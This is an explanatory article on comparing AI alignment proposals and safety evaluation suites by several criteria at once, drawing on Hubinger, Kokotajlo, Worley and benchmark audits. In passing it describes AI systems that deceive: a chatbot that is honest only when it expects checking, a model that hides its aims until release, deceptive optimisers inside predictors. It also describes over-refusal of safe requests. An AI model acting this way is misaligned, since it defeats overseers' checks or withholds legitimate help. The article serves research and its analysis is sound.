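# Comparing alignment proposals and AI evaluation suites on several criteria at once

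## Why several criteria rarely give one ranking

Multi-criteria analysis is a family of methods for choosing among options by several criteria, such as how well each option works, what it costs and how easily someone could defeat it. Governments have used it for decades. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for officials, describes how analysts compared possible sites for radioactive waste. People who work on AI safety face the same kind of choice over alignment proposals and evaluation suites.

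An alignment proposal is a described method for building an AI system that acts as its developers or users intend. One example is OpenAI's fine-tuning of its InstructGPT models in 2022. People wrote example answers and ranked the system's outputs, and OpenAI then trained the system towards the kind of answer they ranked highly. A research agenda is broader, a programme of work towards such methods. A benchmark is a set of tasks or prompts with a rule for scoring an AI system's responses, and an evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks or tests used together to judge a system. One such suite is the Intelligence Index from the firm Artificial Analysis. According to *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026), the firm selects the benchmarks and sets how much each category counts.

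Funders, researchers, regulators and developers all have to choose among alignment proposals or evaluation suites, mostly without a common measure. Foundations, government grant-makers and AI companies pay for alignment research, but according to *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), they share no measure for filtering projects. Researchers who want a safety benchmark have many to choose from. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210. Regulators in the European Union and China, and the US standards agency NIST, have increased demand for safety evidence, but *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that their frameworks mandate no specific benchmark. Companies may not use the published suites at all. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people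 who build safety benchmarks, and those in industry based their own decisions on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest that companies have more options than the literature lists.

### Dominance and the non-dominated set

A criterion is one respect in which someone compares options. For example, someone could compare three hypothetical suites on cost and on coverage, which is the share of the relevant risks that a suite tests.

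| Suite | Risks tested, out of 20 | Cost of testing one model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | £4,000 |
| B | 16 | £10,000 |
| C | 10 | £6,000 |

In the table, suite A tests more risks than C and costs less, so a buyer who cares only about these two criteria has no reason to pick C. A dominates C, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B tests four more risks but costs £6,000 more. The options that no other option dominates form the non-dominated set, or Pareto set, which here is A and B.

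Chia, Attanasio and colleagues (2023), in *E Pluribus Unum*, illustrate the same situation with three recommender systems and two metrics, and conclude that without further assumptions there is no well-defined "best" model. They also call the unranked models equally good, which seems too strong, since being unable to rank A and B from the table doesn't show that they are equal. Someone still has to choose, and Williams, Kendall and Hooten (2018) point out in *Model Selection using Multi-Objective Optimization* that picking one member of the Pareto set implies preferences among the criteria, whether or not anyone states them. For example, a buyer who takes B is paying £1,500 for each additional risk tested.

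The more criteria there are, the less often one option dominates another. Suppose that two options are compared on k criteria, that there are no ties, and that each option is equally likely to win on each criterion, independently of the rest. One option dominates only if it wins on all k, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)^k. That is one half for two criteria, one in 32 for six, and about one in 524,000 for twenty. The Department for Communities and Local Government gives six to twenty criteria as the typical range. Real criteria are not independent. A careful team may build a suite that does well on many of them, which makes dominance more common, but wider coverage tends to cost more, which makes it rarer. The department concludes that dominance is rare in practice.

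Dominance holds only for the criteria on the list and only if the scores are right. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for UK civil servants, compares six options for a crisis-response centre, two of which are dominated by others. It advises keeping both for now because the table leaves out cost. Suite C could also be worth keeping. Suppose its developers keep the prompts secret while A's are public, so that a company could train a model to pass A. A would then no longer dominate C once resistance to gaming was added as a criterion. C would also be back in contention if A's owners withdrew A, since B, at £10,000, doesn't dominate C.

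### Four reasons why a comparison stalls

When two people cannot agree on A or B, it helps to ask what would end the argument.

Sometimes the ranking depends on a fact that nobody has established. Perhaps no one has checked whether B's four extra tests detect anything. If they don't, B's £6,000 buys no additional coverage, and A dominates it after all. Much of the disagreement over alignment proposals is also about unsettled facts. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who put little effort into preventing one must mostly think it implausible. How plausible a takeover is remains a factual question, however speculative. Existing scores can also be unreliable. In a comparison of five safety benchmarks, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that the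 method of judging responses affected the safety estimates more than the choice of prompts did.

People can also agree on every fact and want the answer for different purposes. Jha and colleagues separate three things that researchers mean by alignment: that a system reliably does the task it is given, that its use does not worsen harmful trends in society, and that it does not pursue its own goals against human interests. A method that reduces hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) looks like progress to someone worried about misinformation, but because it makes the system more competent, it may look like a step backwards to someone worried about takeover, unless other safeguards come with it. Jha and colleagues consider the reply that these aims mostly converge, and grant that filtering the training data can serve more than one of them with little downside. Their case is conceptual,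 and they leave measuring how often the aims conflict to later research. It still follows that an auditor looking for demographic bias and an auditor looking for self-replication need separate comparisons, each with a different list of twenty risks.

Suppose two laboratories also have the same purpose, but one would pay up to £2,000 to test one more risk and the other no more than £1,000. B's extra tests cost £1,500 each, so the first laboratory buys B and the second buys A, and neither has made a mistake. The laboratories disagree over trade-offs, which a benchmark's designers can leave to the users. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark that keeps a separate score for each criterion and lets users request comparisons under their own weights. If the designers allow only one set of weights, the benchmark is an ordinary leaderboard, however many criteria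 it uses.

A better product can remove a trade-off. For example, a suite that tested 16 risks for £4,000 would dominate both A and B. Other trade-offs are harder to remove. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, model an AI that gives public advice in a game between an attacker and a defender, both of whom have less computing power or information than the AI. They prove a fundamental trade-off between helping the defender and keeping the advice public. How much of this result applies to a deployed chatbot depends on how well the game describes one, but it does show that better engineering cannot remove every conflict between criteria.

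The remaining possibility is that the criteria have no common measure. Suppose B's prompts come from private conversations whose participants never agreed to this use. Some evaluators would say that no amount of extra coverage could make up for this, because they reject any trade-off between coverage and consent. Officials at the Department for Communities and Local Government allow for such cases, perhaps where ethical issues are central, though they think most public decisions do admit trade-offs. Criteria in different units can still be comparable, though they are easily mistaken for incomparable ones. For example, anyone with a price per risk can compare A and B on pounds and risks.

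### The steps of a comparison

The published procedures have the same core but divide the work into different numbers of steps. The department's manual has eight, and the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* has ten.

1. List the options. One that is missing here cannot win.
2. Pick the criteria. The Commission's staff warn that defining the concept and its indicators may take up to two thirds of the total time.
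3. Score each option on each criterion. The result is a table like the one above, with a row for each option.
4. Rescale the scores, so that criteria in different units share one scale and a higher number is always better.
5. Weight the criteria, which means setting how much each one counts.
6. Combine the weighted scores. The usual rule is a weighted average, which is compensatory: a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. Other rules treat the criteria as voters, the approach of *Beyond Arrow* (2026), and these can run into majority cycles, where most criteria favour A over B, B over C, and C over A.
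7. Test whether the order survives other reasonable scores and weights.

*HugSelect* (2026), a framework for choosing among published AI models, follows the sequence explicitly. Its running example turns a user's request into five criteria, including task, licence and file format. A match on task or licence scores 1 and a mismatch scores 0, while quantities such as the number of downloads are scaled from 0 to 1. The five weights are 25, 25, 20, 15 and 15 per cent. The software ranks the models by weighted sum and then runs a sensitivity analysis.

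Most comparisons are less explicit about their criteria and weights. A manager who glances at the table of suites and picks B has still chosen criteria and weighed them, probably without testing anything.

A worked example in the UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated May 2024) shows the effect the last three steps can have. The example scores four policy options from 0 to 100 on four criteria. The two right-hand columns give the weighted averages under two sets of weights.

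| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Weights 25, 50, 10, 15 | Weights 20, 60, 10, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 85 | 82.5 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 | 30 | 78.5 | 83 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 32.5 | 27 |

Option B loses to A on every criterion, so it drops out whatever the weights. A, C and D are all non-dominated. Moving ten percentage points of weight onto criterion 2 is enough to put C ahead of A, by half a point. Being non-dominated is only weak evidence that an option is good, however. D qualifies only because it leads on criterion 3, and if the other criteria share the remaining weight equally, criterion 3 needs about 69 per cent of the total before D comes first.

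### Why a plain average is already a choice of weights

Giving every criterion the same weight doesn't avoid the argument about weights, because equal weights are also a choice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for building country rankings, states that "equal weighting does not mean 'no weights'". The three suites are an example.

One way to combine the criteria is to score each from 0, for the worst of the three suites, to 100, for the best, and average the scores. Suite A then gets 33 for coverage and 100 for cost, an average of 67, and beats B, which gets 100 and 0, an average of 50. If the scales instead cover the full possible range, from no risks to all 20 for coverage and from a budget ceiling of £40,000 down to nothing for cost, A gets 60 and 90, an average of 75, and loses to B, which gets 80 and 75, an average of 77.5. The winner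 changes because each pair of scales implies a different price for coverage, which nobody had discussed. On the first pair, a difference of six risks counts as much as £6,000, or £1,000 a risk. On the second, 20 risks count as much as £40,000, or £2,000 a risk. B's extra tests cost £1,500 per risk, which is too much at the first price but worth paying at the second.

Chia and colleagues had this problem when they organised EvalRS 2022, a competition in which about 50 teams built music recommenders. They rescaled each metric by the gap between their own baseline and the best entry from an earlier round, then took a weighted mean. They later called the scoring the event's key weakness because it confused a metric's scale with its importance.

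Equal weights also give more influence to whatever a suite tests repeatedly. If three of the five benchmarks in a suite test for toxic language, toxicity makes up 60 per cent of the average, though no one decided that it should. Lin and Lin measured this effect by adding copies of existing benchmarks to a collection of published scores covering 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations. The copies contained no new information, but with equal weights they moved models by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. With a rule that splits the weight among benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average was 0.63. Similar benchmarks are not always copies, though. A second toxicity test may well measure something new, and someone still has to decide how much extra weight toxicity should get for it.

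The type of average also matters. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 programming tasks, measures how much an AI agent speeds up existing code. It combines the results with a harmonic mean, which uses the reciprocal of each result, so a near-zero speed-up becomes a very large number. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 per cent of the weight in a submission's score, and that a single task carried 33.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Penalising near-failures this heavily may be reasonable, but readers of the leaderboard are unlikely to guess that one task carried a third of the weight when each of the 498 nominally counts once.

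## Criteria used to compare alignment proposals

People who compare alignment proposals have chosen quite different criteria. Earlier writing mostly dealt with one proposal at a time, so Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described eleven ways to train a very capable AI system safely and judged each on the same four explicit criteria.

- Outer alignment: if a model really pursued the objective that its developers trained it on, would they like the result?
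- Inner alignment: does the training ensure that the model pursues that objective, and not something else that happened to earn the same rewards?
- Training competitiveness: could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford the method without throwing that lead away?
- Performance competitiveness: would the finished system do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do?

Outer and inner alignment are easy to confuse. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give answers that customers rate highly. If customers rate flattery highest, the objective is bad and outer alignment fails. If they rate honesty highest, but the chatbot has learned to be honest only when it expects someone to check, inner alignment fails.

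Hubinger calls all four criteria necessary. He notes that doing nothing is quite safe, since it cannot directly cause a catastrophe, but it also doesn't help anyone. A plain average can rank doing nothing too high. It might score 100 on both kinds of alignment, 100 on training competitiveness because it costs nothing, and 0 on performance competitiveness. Its average would then be 75, higher than that of a proposal that scored 70 on everything.

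If a proposal has to meet all four criteria to succeed, it makes more sense to compare proposals by their probability of meeting all four than by their average across the criteria. Suppose one proposal has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, while another has a 90 per cent chance on three of them and 20 per cent on the fourth. The second has the higher average, 72.5 per cent against 70. But if the criteria are independent, the first has about a 24 per cent chance of meeting all four (0.7⁴), and the second about 15 per cent (0.9³ × 0.2).

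### Three proposals without a clear winner

Three of the eleven proposals differ enough to show how the criteria work. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate the answers they produce together. The person then works with the improved model, and the cycle repeats. In the limit, the model behaves like an enormous tree of people consulting one another. In the version summarised here, the person also occasionally uses an earlier model to inspect the newer one for deception.

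In microscope AI, developers train a model to predict some body of data, then extract its knowledge for people to use, which avoids building an AI that acts at all. They extract the knowledge with transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a network has learned. In debate, two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Each copy can cross-examine earlier versions of the other and search the other's internals for signs of deception.

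| Criterion | Imitative amplification | Microscope AI | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Hopeful, because the tree contains only people, but they could still follow a bad policy | Probably fails for a perfect predictor, perhaps not for a real one | Open: honest arguments would have to be the winning ones |
| Inner alignment | Depends on catching deception as soon as it starts | Sidesteps many of the worst problems, if tools can tell prediction from optimisation | Unclear what to check for, since the second debater must argue for things it doesn't believe |
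| Training competitiveness | Likely for reasoning and decisions, unlikely for fine movement | Likely for training the predictor, unknown for extracting its knowledge | Similar self-play worked in games, but human judges limit the data |
| Performance competitiveness | Depends on whether people can break every hard task into easier ones | Perhaps the biggest doubt, because no AI agent acts | Strong in theory |

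The last entry is based on a proof that, in an idealised debate, arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other can convince a judge with limited computing time of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, a huge class of problems. For two rival methods, including a version of amplification that rewards a person's approval, the known result covers only NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Hubinger adds that no real model is arbitrarily strong, so the practical difference may be minimal.

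On the most natural reading of these verdicts, none of the three proposals dominates another, because amplification looks best on outer alignment, microscope AI on inner alignment and debate on performance. Hubinger doesn't go as far as this ordering, since he argues in words and gives no numbers or ranks. Most of his verdicts are conditional, which is different from a middling score. Amplification, for example, does very well on performance if people can break every hard task into easier ones, but may fail if they can't, so scoring it requires guessing whether they can. A survey of experts later produced numbers for whole research areas.

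The verdicts also fit badly with the claim that all four criteria are necessary. Hubinger thinks microscope AI is probably not outer aligned, because of an argument that a perfect predictor could contain a deceptive optimiser. He doesn't reject the proposal for that reason, partly because the argument concerns a limit that no computer can reach, and partly because transparency tools might catch the optimiser. So success on inner alignment can make up for failure on outer alignment. In practice, he seems to require a system that is aligned overall and competitive.

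Transparency tools also complicate the comparison because they affect several criteria at once. If the tools are poor, an overseer may miss deception, which is bad for inner alignment. The safety check may also be very hard to pass, which is bad for training competitiveness. It is reasonable to count both harms, but not to multiply the chances of meeting each criterion as if they were independent. If each criterion has a 70 per cent chance only because the tools have a 70 per cent chance of working, the chance of meeting both is 70 per cent, not 49. All three proposals rely on such tools, so the same weakness could cause several to fail at once, which matters to anyone who wants to combine them.

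### Cost, date and performance

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020), published two months before Hubinger's paper, divides competitiveness differently, into performance, cost and date. Performance is how well a system does the relevant tasks compared with its rivals, cost is what people pay to build and run it, and date is how soon they can have it. Which one matters most depends on the future one expects, and Kokotajlo sketches three futures as illustrations, not forecasts.

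In the first scenario, one project's AI improves so quickly that its owners gain a decisive advantage. The completion date is then almost all that matters, and a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In the second, AI agents take over the economy gradually over several decades, so a few months' delay hardly matters, but cost and performance do. In the third, powerful factions spend almost a decade scheming against each other with the help of AI advisers, so performance matters much more than price.

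Which proposal is best depends on how quickly AI improves. Kokotajlo rates value learning, which trains AI systems to have human values, as very good on performance and fairly good on cost, but slow, because it is probably harder to get right. He rates amplification as reasonably quick but weaker on cost and performance. Value learning therefore suits a future in which AI improves gradually. Amplification suits one in which AI improves suddenly, because it only has to be good enough to start the rapid improvement. Two funders with the same values and the same scores could prefer different proposals because one expects faster progress.

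The future one expects can change a proposal's score on a criterion as well as the criterion's weight. Impact regularisation, for example, means designing an AI to avoid large effects on the world. Kokotajlo thinks such a system could compete in a gradually changing economy but would make a poor adviser to a world leader, who wants large effects. He describes his ratings as "hot takes", and each rests on a sentence or two of reasoning, so his method is more useful here than the ratings.

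Hubinger replied that his training competitiveness roughly combines Kokotajlo's cost and date competitiveness, while his performance competitiveness corresponds to Kokotajlo's category of the same name. He slightly preferred his own division because it shows developers whether to improve the training process or the objective. He granted that Kokotajlo's is more general, since it also covers proposals that aren't based on current machine learning.

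The match isn't exact, because Kokotajlo's cost includes the expense of running a system and training competitiveness doesn't. If a safety method has a second model check every answer, tripling the running cost, it does worse on cost but not on training competitiveness. Kokotajlo accepted the gap and expected running costs to matter much less than the cost of creating the system. He also wanted to keep cost and date separate, because a well-specified method might need enormous computing power while a vague one needs little power but years of careful testing. He suspected that the two are, if anything, slightly opposed, in which case a single score for both would hide a trade-off.

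Some readers of the online post that became Hubinger's paper thought that two of its criteria, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness, counted the same thing twice. They argued that if more training always improved performance, both criteria would describe the rate at which resources turn into performance. Others replied that most training methods eventually level off, after which extra money doesn't help. The reply seems right for any single method, though a developer can often spend the money on a larger model instead.

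### Worley's case for avoiding false positives

Neither list gives special weight to the possibility of being wrong about a proposal. Worley (2018) puts that first in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), and his argument has five steps.

1. Someone will build AGI eventually.
2. The result will probably be either an enormous benefit or an existential catastrophe, with little in between.
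3. Rejecting a method that would have worked, a false negative, mostly delays the benefit. Backing a method that then fails, a false positive, can cause the catastrophe.
4. Researchers cannot easily make fewer mistakes overall, but they can accept more of one kind to get fewer of the other, for instance by dropping ideas that they think less likely to work.
5. So, all else being equal, they should prefer the option with the lower risk of a false positive.

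Let p be the probability that an alignment method works, F the loss from backing a method that fails (a false positive) and N the loss from rejecting one that works (a false negative). Backing the method has an expected loss of (1 − p)F and rejecting it has an expected loss of pN, so backing it is better only if p/(1 − p) is greater than F/N. If a false positive leads to a catastrophe 99 times as bad as the delay from a false negative, backing the method is better only if it has a more than 99 per cent chance of working.

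But this assumes that everyone else waits. Suppose that while cautious researchers look for a better method, a rival builds an unaligned system and causes the same catastrophe. The expected loss from rejecting the method is then F, and the expected loss from backing it is (1 − p)F, so backing it is better for any p above zero. Worley's own first step makes this possibility hard to dismiss. Hubinger's remark about doing nothing applies again here, since rejecting a method is only as safe as the default path it leaves the world on. Real decisions probably fall between the two calculations, depending largely on what rivals would do, which nobody can learn by studying the method or its design.

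Worley later used the argument to rank three broad approaches by their risk of a false positive. He judged the risk to be lowest for ambitious value learning, in which an AI learns what people want and gives it to them. Iterated distillation and amplification, the family that includes imitative amplification, came second. The riskiest was what he called normative embedded agency, which means building an AI around decision-making rules that are supposed to keep it aligned.

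The first comparison is a dominance argument for value learning over amplification. Amplification also has to work out what people care about, so it can fail in every way that value learning can, and it might pick up other aims as its capabilities grow with each round. Amplification is better than the rule-based approach because it moves in small steps and gives people chances to stop and check. Value learning is also better than the rule-based approach, because designers need correct rules only for learning values, not for every kind of decision.

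The dominance argument is weaker than it looks. Even if amplification shares all of value learning's risks, they may not be equally large in both, and amplification's chances to stop and check could make them smaller. Worley counts those chances in amplification's favor when he compares it with the rule-based approach, but not when he compares it with value learning. He concedes that his versions of the approaches may be straw men, and that people would more likely use the rule-based ideas to support the other two approaches than on their own.

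His top choice is also the one that Kokotajlo considers slow. Both could be right if the difficulty of value learning causes delay rather than a hidden failure. Comparing the proposals would then require deciding how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

Worley treats a low risk of false positives as a strong merit but not a requirement. In the 2018 paper he asks whether researchers should assume that an AGI will have a mind. Assuming that it won't carries less risk of false positives, because methods that work only on algorithms and behaviour don't depend on it having one. He still recommends assuming that it will, because he thinks such methods are unlikely to succeed. They optimise a measure of alignment, and optimising a measure tends to make it less accurate. In colonial Hanoi, for example, officials paid a bounty for rat tails, so people cut off the tails and let the rats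 go to breed.

This exception fits poorly with his definitions. If anyone backs a method that is likely to fail, it is likely to become a false positive, so the false-positive risk should already include the method's low chance of success. Scoring the two separately would count that low chance twice.

### When alignment work raises risk

An alignment method can also cause harm even when it works. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways alignment work could increase large-scale risks from accidents or misuse.

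Work on an alignment proposal could speed up AI capabilities more than it improves safeguards. Better-aligned products are more useful, so they earn money that companies can spend on stronger models. Safety research can also produce ideas for better designs. One team that worked on letting models handle longer texts said it drew inspiration from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Guest and colleagues think such accidental contributions may be small, since so many people are already trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

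An alignment technique could give a false sense of security, either about one system or about AI in general. Some researchers cite an early Bing chatbot that behaved badly in public. Microsoft could apparently have improved it with existing techniques, but these researchers suggest the world may have been better off because Microsoft didn't, since the episode raised awareness of alignment problems without causing much harm. If so, a technique can score worse because it works well on today's systems, though it is hard to see how anyone could test this.

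A third problem, the "dangerous valley", arises when alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose that a release would earn the developer £1 billion and benefit society by £5 billion in total, while a catastrophe would cost the developer £10 billion and society £1,000 billion. The developer can expect to gain from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 per cent, but society can expect to gain only if it is below 0.5 per cent. If an alignment method cuts the chance from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, the developer has reason to release a system it would otherwise have held back, and society faces an expected net loss of £45 billion (£50 billion from the risk of catastrophe, less the £5 billion benefit). A method that cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent would give society an expected net gain of £4 billion.

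Finally, alignment to a developer with bad intentions helps that developer. A totalitarian government, for example, could use a reliable system for mass surveillance.

Guest and colleagues consider alignment work extremely valuable, but they advise governments and charities to favour work that reduces large-scale risk the most relative to how much it increases usefulness, mainly because companies already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. For instance, training on human feedback can make a model better at summarising text and refusing harmful requests, and a company might well have paid for it anyway.

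The ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness can mislead as a criterion. Suppose project X reduces risk by 10 units and increases usefulness by 10, while project Y reduces risk by 1 and increases usefulness by 0.1. Y has ten times the ratio but removes only a tenth as much risk as X. If a company would fund X anyway, a charity should choose Y, but if nobody else would fund X, choosing by the ratio would select the wrong project. A more direct criterion would be how much risk the funding removes that would otherwise remain.

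A charity that follows the ratio would also count usefulness against a project, whereas Hubinger counts it in a proposal's favour because people may not adopt a less useful system. The two positions are compatible, since Hubinger is judging complete methods and Guest and colleagues are advising on where an extra pound does most good. But a table with a column from each would both reward and penalise usefulness.

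To assess a particular project, Guest and colleagues suggest asking how far it would reduce accident and misuse risks, how far it would increase them, and whether anyone could mitigate the increase. A reduction can offset an increase, and this trade-off is easier to defend than most because both are amounts of risk. However, a funder who also used the ratio would count some harms twice, because faster progress in capabilities is one of the reasons usefulness counts against a project. Merging all the lists would also count some harms more than once. For example, a model that hides its real aims until after release would lose points for inner alignment, false positives and false security.

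### What a funder asked for in 2025

Laboratories also plan their own safety work, as Google DeepMind did in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A public funder must also tell outside applicants how it will judge their ideas. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, an international fund offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The institute's *How to apply* lists five criteria. Proposals should be relevant to the fund's aims, feasible and innovative. They should also be actionable, meaning that people can use the results. Finally, the team and the resources it requests should be likely to deliver the proposed work.

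The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states that applications "must pass all criteria to be successful", which suggests that all five criteria are requirements. But when asked which criterion counted most at the first stage, the institute replied that it evaluated these short initial applications "holistically". Both answers could be true if each criterion has a minimum and reviewers weigh strengths against weaknesses once an application meets every minimum. A funder needs some second rule like this because it can't use requirements alone to choose between proposals that meet them all.

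According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and financed 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Each funder in the coalition, which includes Anthropic and OpenAI, could also apply its own criteria, so the five published criteria may not explain every decision.

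The institute treated cost only as a requirement. It told applicants that a larger request would not reduce their chances as long as they justified it fully. The drawback is that a £1 million grant uses up as much money as twenty grants of £50,000. But a fund that rewarded low bids would encourage applicants to promise too much for too little money.

The five criteria partly overlap. Relevance includes filling gaps in knowledge, which is close to innovation, and providing useful insights for policymakers, which is close to actionability. Budget is covered under both feasibility and the team's resources. The overlap does little harm if reviewers only check that a proposal meets each criterion, but if they add up scores, a proposal that is very useful to policymakers gets credit for that twice.

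The UK AI Security Institute used broader criteria for another grant scheme. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, a panel assessed those on "merit and potential impact", and the institute chose 20. Having only two broad criteria makes assessors less likely to count the same quality twice, but gives applicants less guidance on how to improve.

In 2020, Hubinger asked whether a complete method would work if someone built it, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project asked whether a particular team would produce something useful, usually within 6 to 24 months. The project's five criteria include neither kind of competitiveness. They also include no separate test of whether the research itself could make AI more dangerous, although applicants had to consider risks under feasibility. The differences may be due more to the kind of decision than to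 the five years between the two, since a funder has to judge people and budgets, which someone comparing ideas does not. The criteria may also end up being used for only one round, because the institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Hubinger's questions still apply to the projects the fund supported. One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that is developing Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden agendas. Microscope AI had a similar appeal in 2020, but it also had a commercial weakness because many customers want an AI that acts for them.

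## Criteria used to judge evaluation suites

Evaluation suites are easier to score than alignment proposals because people can run them, whereas many proposals describe systems that nobody has built. Buyers mostly want to know about a suite's coverage, validity, reliability, robustness and cost. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) lists similar criteria for traditional supercomputer benchmarks: relevance, representativeness, fairness, repeatability, cost-effectiveness, scalability and transparency.

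### Coverage

A suite's coverage depends on the auditor's list of risks. The hypothetical suite B covers 80 per cent of the earlier list of 20. If a second auditor adds 20 more risks and B tests none of them, its coverage drops to 40 per cent.

The result also depends on how finely the list divides the risks. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts with the single label "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an operation and role-playing in a story. A suite that contained only the role-playing prompts would still count as covering violence.

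Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 safety benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one covers and whether they understand it, because no list can include a risk that nobody has thought of.

- 170 benchmarks, or 81 per cent, test only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).
- 33 look for new forms of risks that people already expect, for example by automatically varying the prompts.
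- Five deal with problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as what happens when real data differ from the training data.
- Two can turn up behaviour that nobody foresaw.

These are counts of benchmarks, so they don't measure the coverage of any particular suite. A company could combine ten fixed tests with one open-ended search and be reasonably well covered. But someone who picked ten of the 210 benchmarks at random would have about a 91 per cent chance of missing both of the last two. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call their counts indicative, which is precise enough when the gap is 170 to two. They also found that only 72 benchmarks include a statement of which risks they leave out, which any designer could add with little effort.

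A suite can test for a risk and still show little about how serious the failures are. Suppose two chatbots each fail two prompts out of 100. One insults the user twice, and the other twice explains how to make a nerve agent. Both have the same pass rate, 98 per cent. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79 per cent rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 grade severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their grades.

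Severity grades matter because they determine how many small failures equal a large one. For a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers, Yu and colleagues started from a clinical scale with levels 0, 1, 2 and 3. With the help of experts, they converted these levels to severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A failure at level 3 therefore counts ten times as much as one at level 1, instead of three times as much as it would with the original numbers.

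Coverage is also hard to compare when benchmarks use the same word for different things. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks and records how they define their metrics. Some metrics that share a name have very different definitions.

| Name of the metric | In one benchmark | In another |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | SimpleQA: correct short factual answers | RuLES: obedience to explicit rules |
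| Safety score | NESSiE: no leaks of forbidden information | MedSafetyBench: a weighted score for medical safety |
| Refusal rate | SafetyPrompts: refusals of harmful requests | OR-Bench: refusals of safe requests |

A high refusal rate is a good result in SafetyPrompts but a bad one in OR-Bench, so averaging the two rates would give a meaningless number. Solanke gives examples of such conflicts and concedes that a full count would make the case stronger. Without that count, we don't know how common they are.

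Scores with different names can also come from the same test. NESSiE reports safety, helpfulness and a joint score, all based on the same paired cases and keyword matching. A suite that listed them as three tests would look broader than it is. The joint score is still useful because it requires a model both to withhold forbidden information and to provide authorised information. A model that refuses everything would average 50 per cent across safety and helpfulness but get zero on the joint score. A model that scores 80 per cent on each could have a joint score anywhere from 60 to 80 per cent.

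Solanke also found that 165 of the 195 benchmarks are only in English. A suite built only from those could cover every risk on an auditor's list without testing how a model behaves in Hindi.

### Validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe how researchers reach such a conclusion. Researchers first define a phenomenon, such as multi-step mathematical reasoning. They then choose a task to represent it, which in the benchmark GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and a metric, which in this case is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Finally, they use the score to make a claim about the phenomenon.

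Each step can go wrong. Suppose designers want to know whether a chatbot is harmless, and define harmlessness as refusing dangerous requests. This definition leaves out bad advice to someone in distress. They then take 200 requests from an internet forum, which may not resemble what customers type. Finally, they count any response containing the words "I can't" as a refusal, even if it goes on to give the instructions. If the chatbot scores 98 per cent, the designers can claim only that it usually writes "I can't" in reply to requests like these, not that it is harmless.

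Bean and colleagues had 29 experts check these steps in 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, often including those in alignment benchmarks. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12 per cent used only questions from datasets that happened to be available, and another 27 per cent used some such questions. Reusing questions this way can distort the results. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

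In the audit, 53.4 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of validity. The bar was fairly low, since an argument that the design captured users' intentions better could count. The audit also has its own measurement error. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is enough to trust the broad results, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

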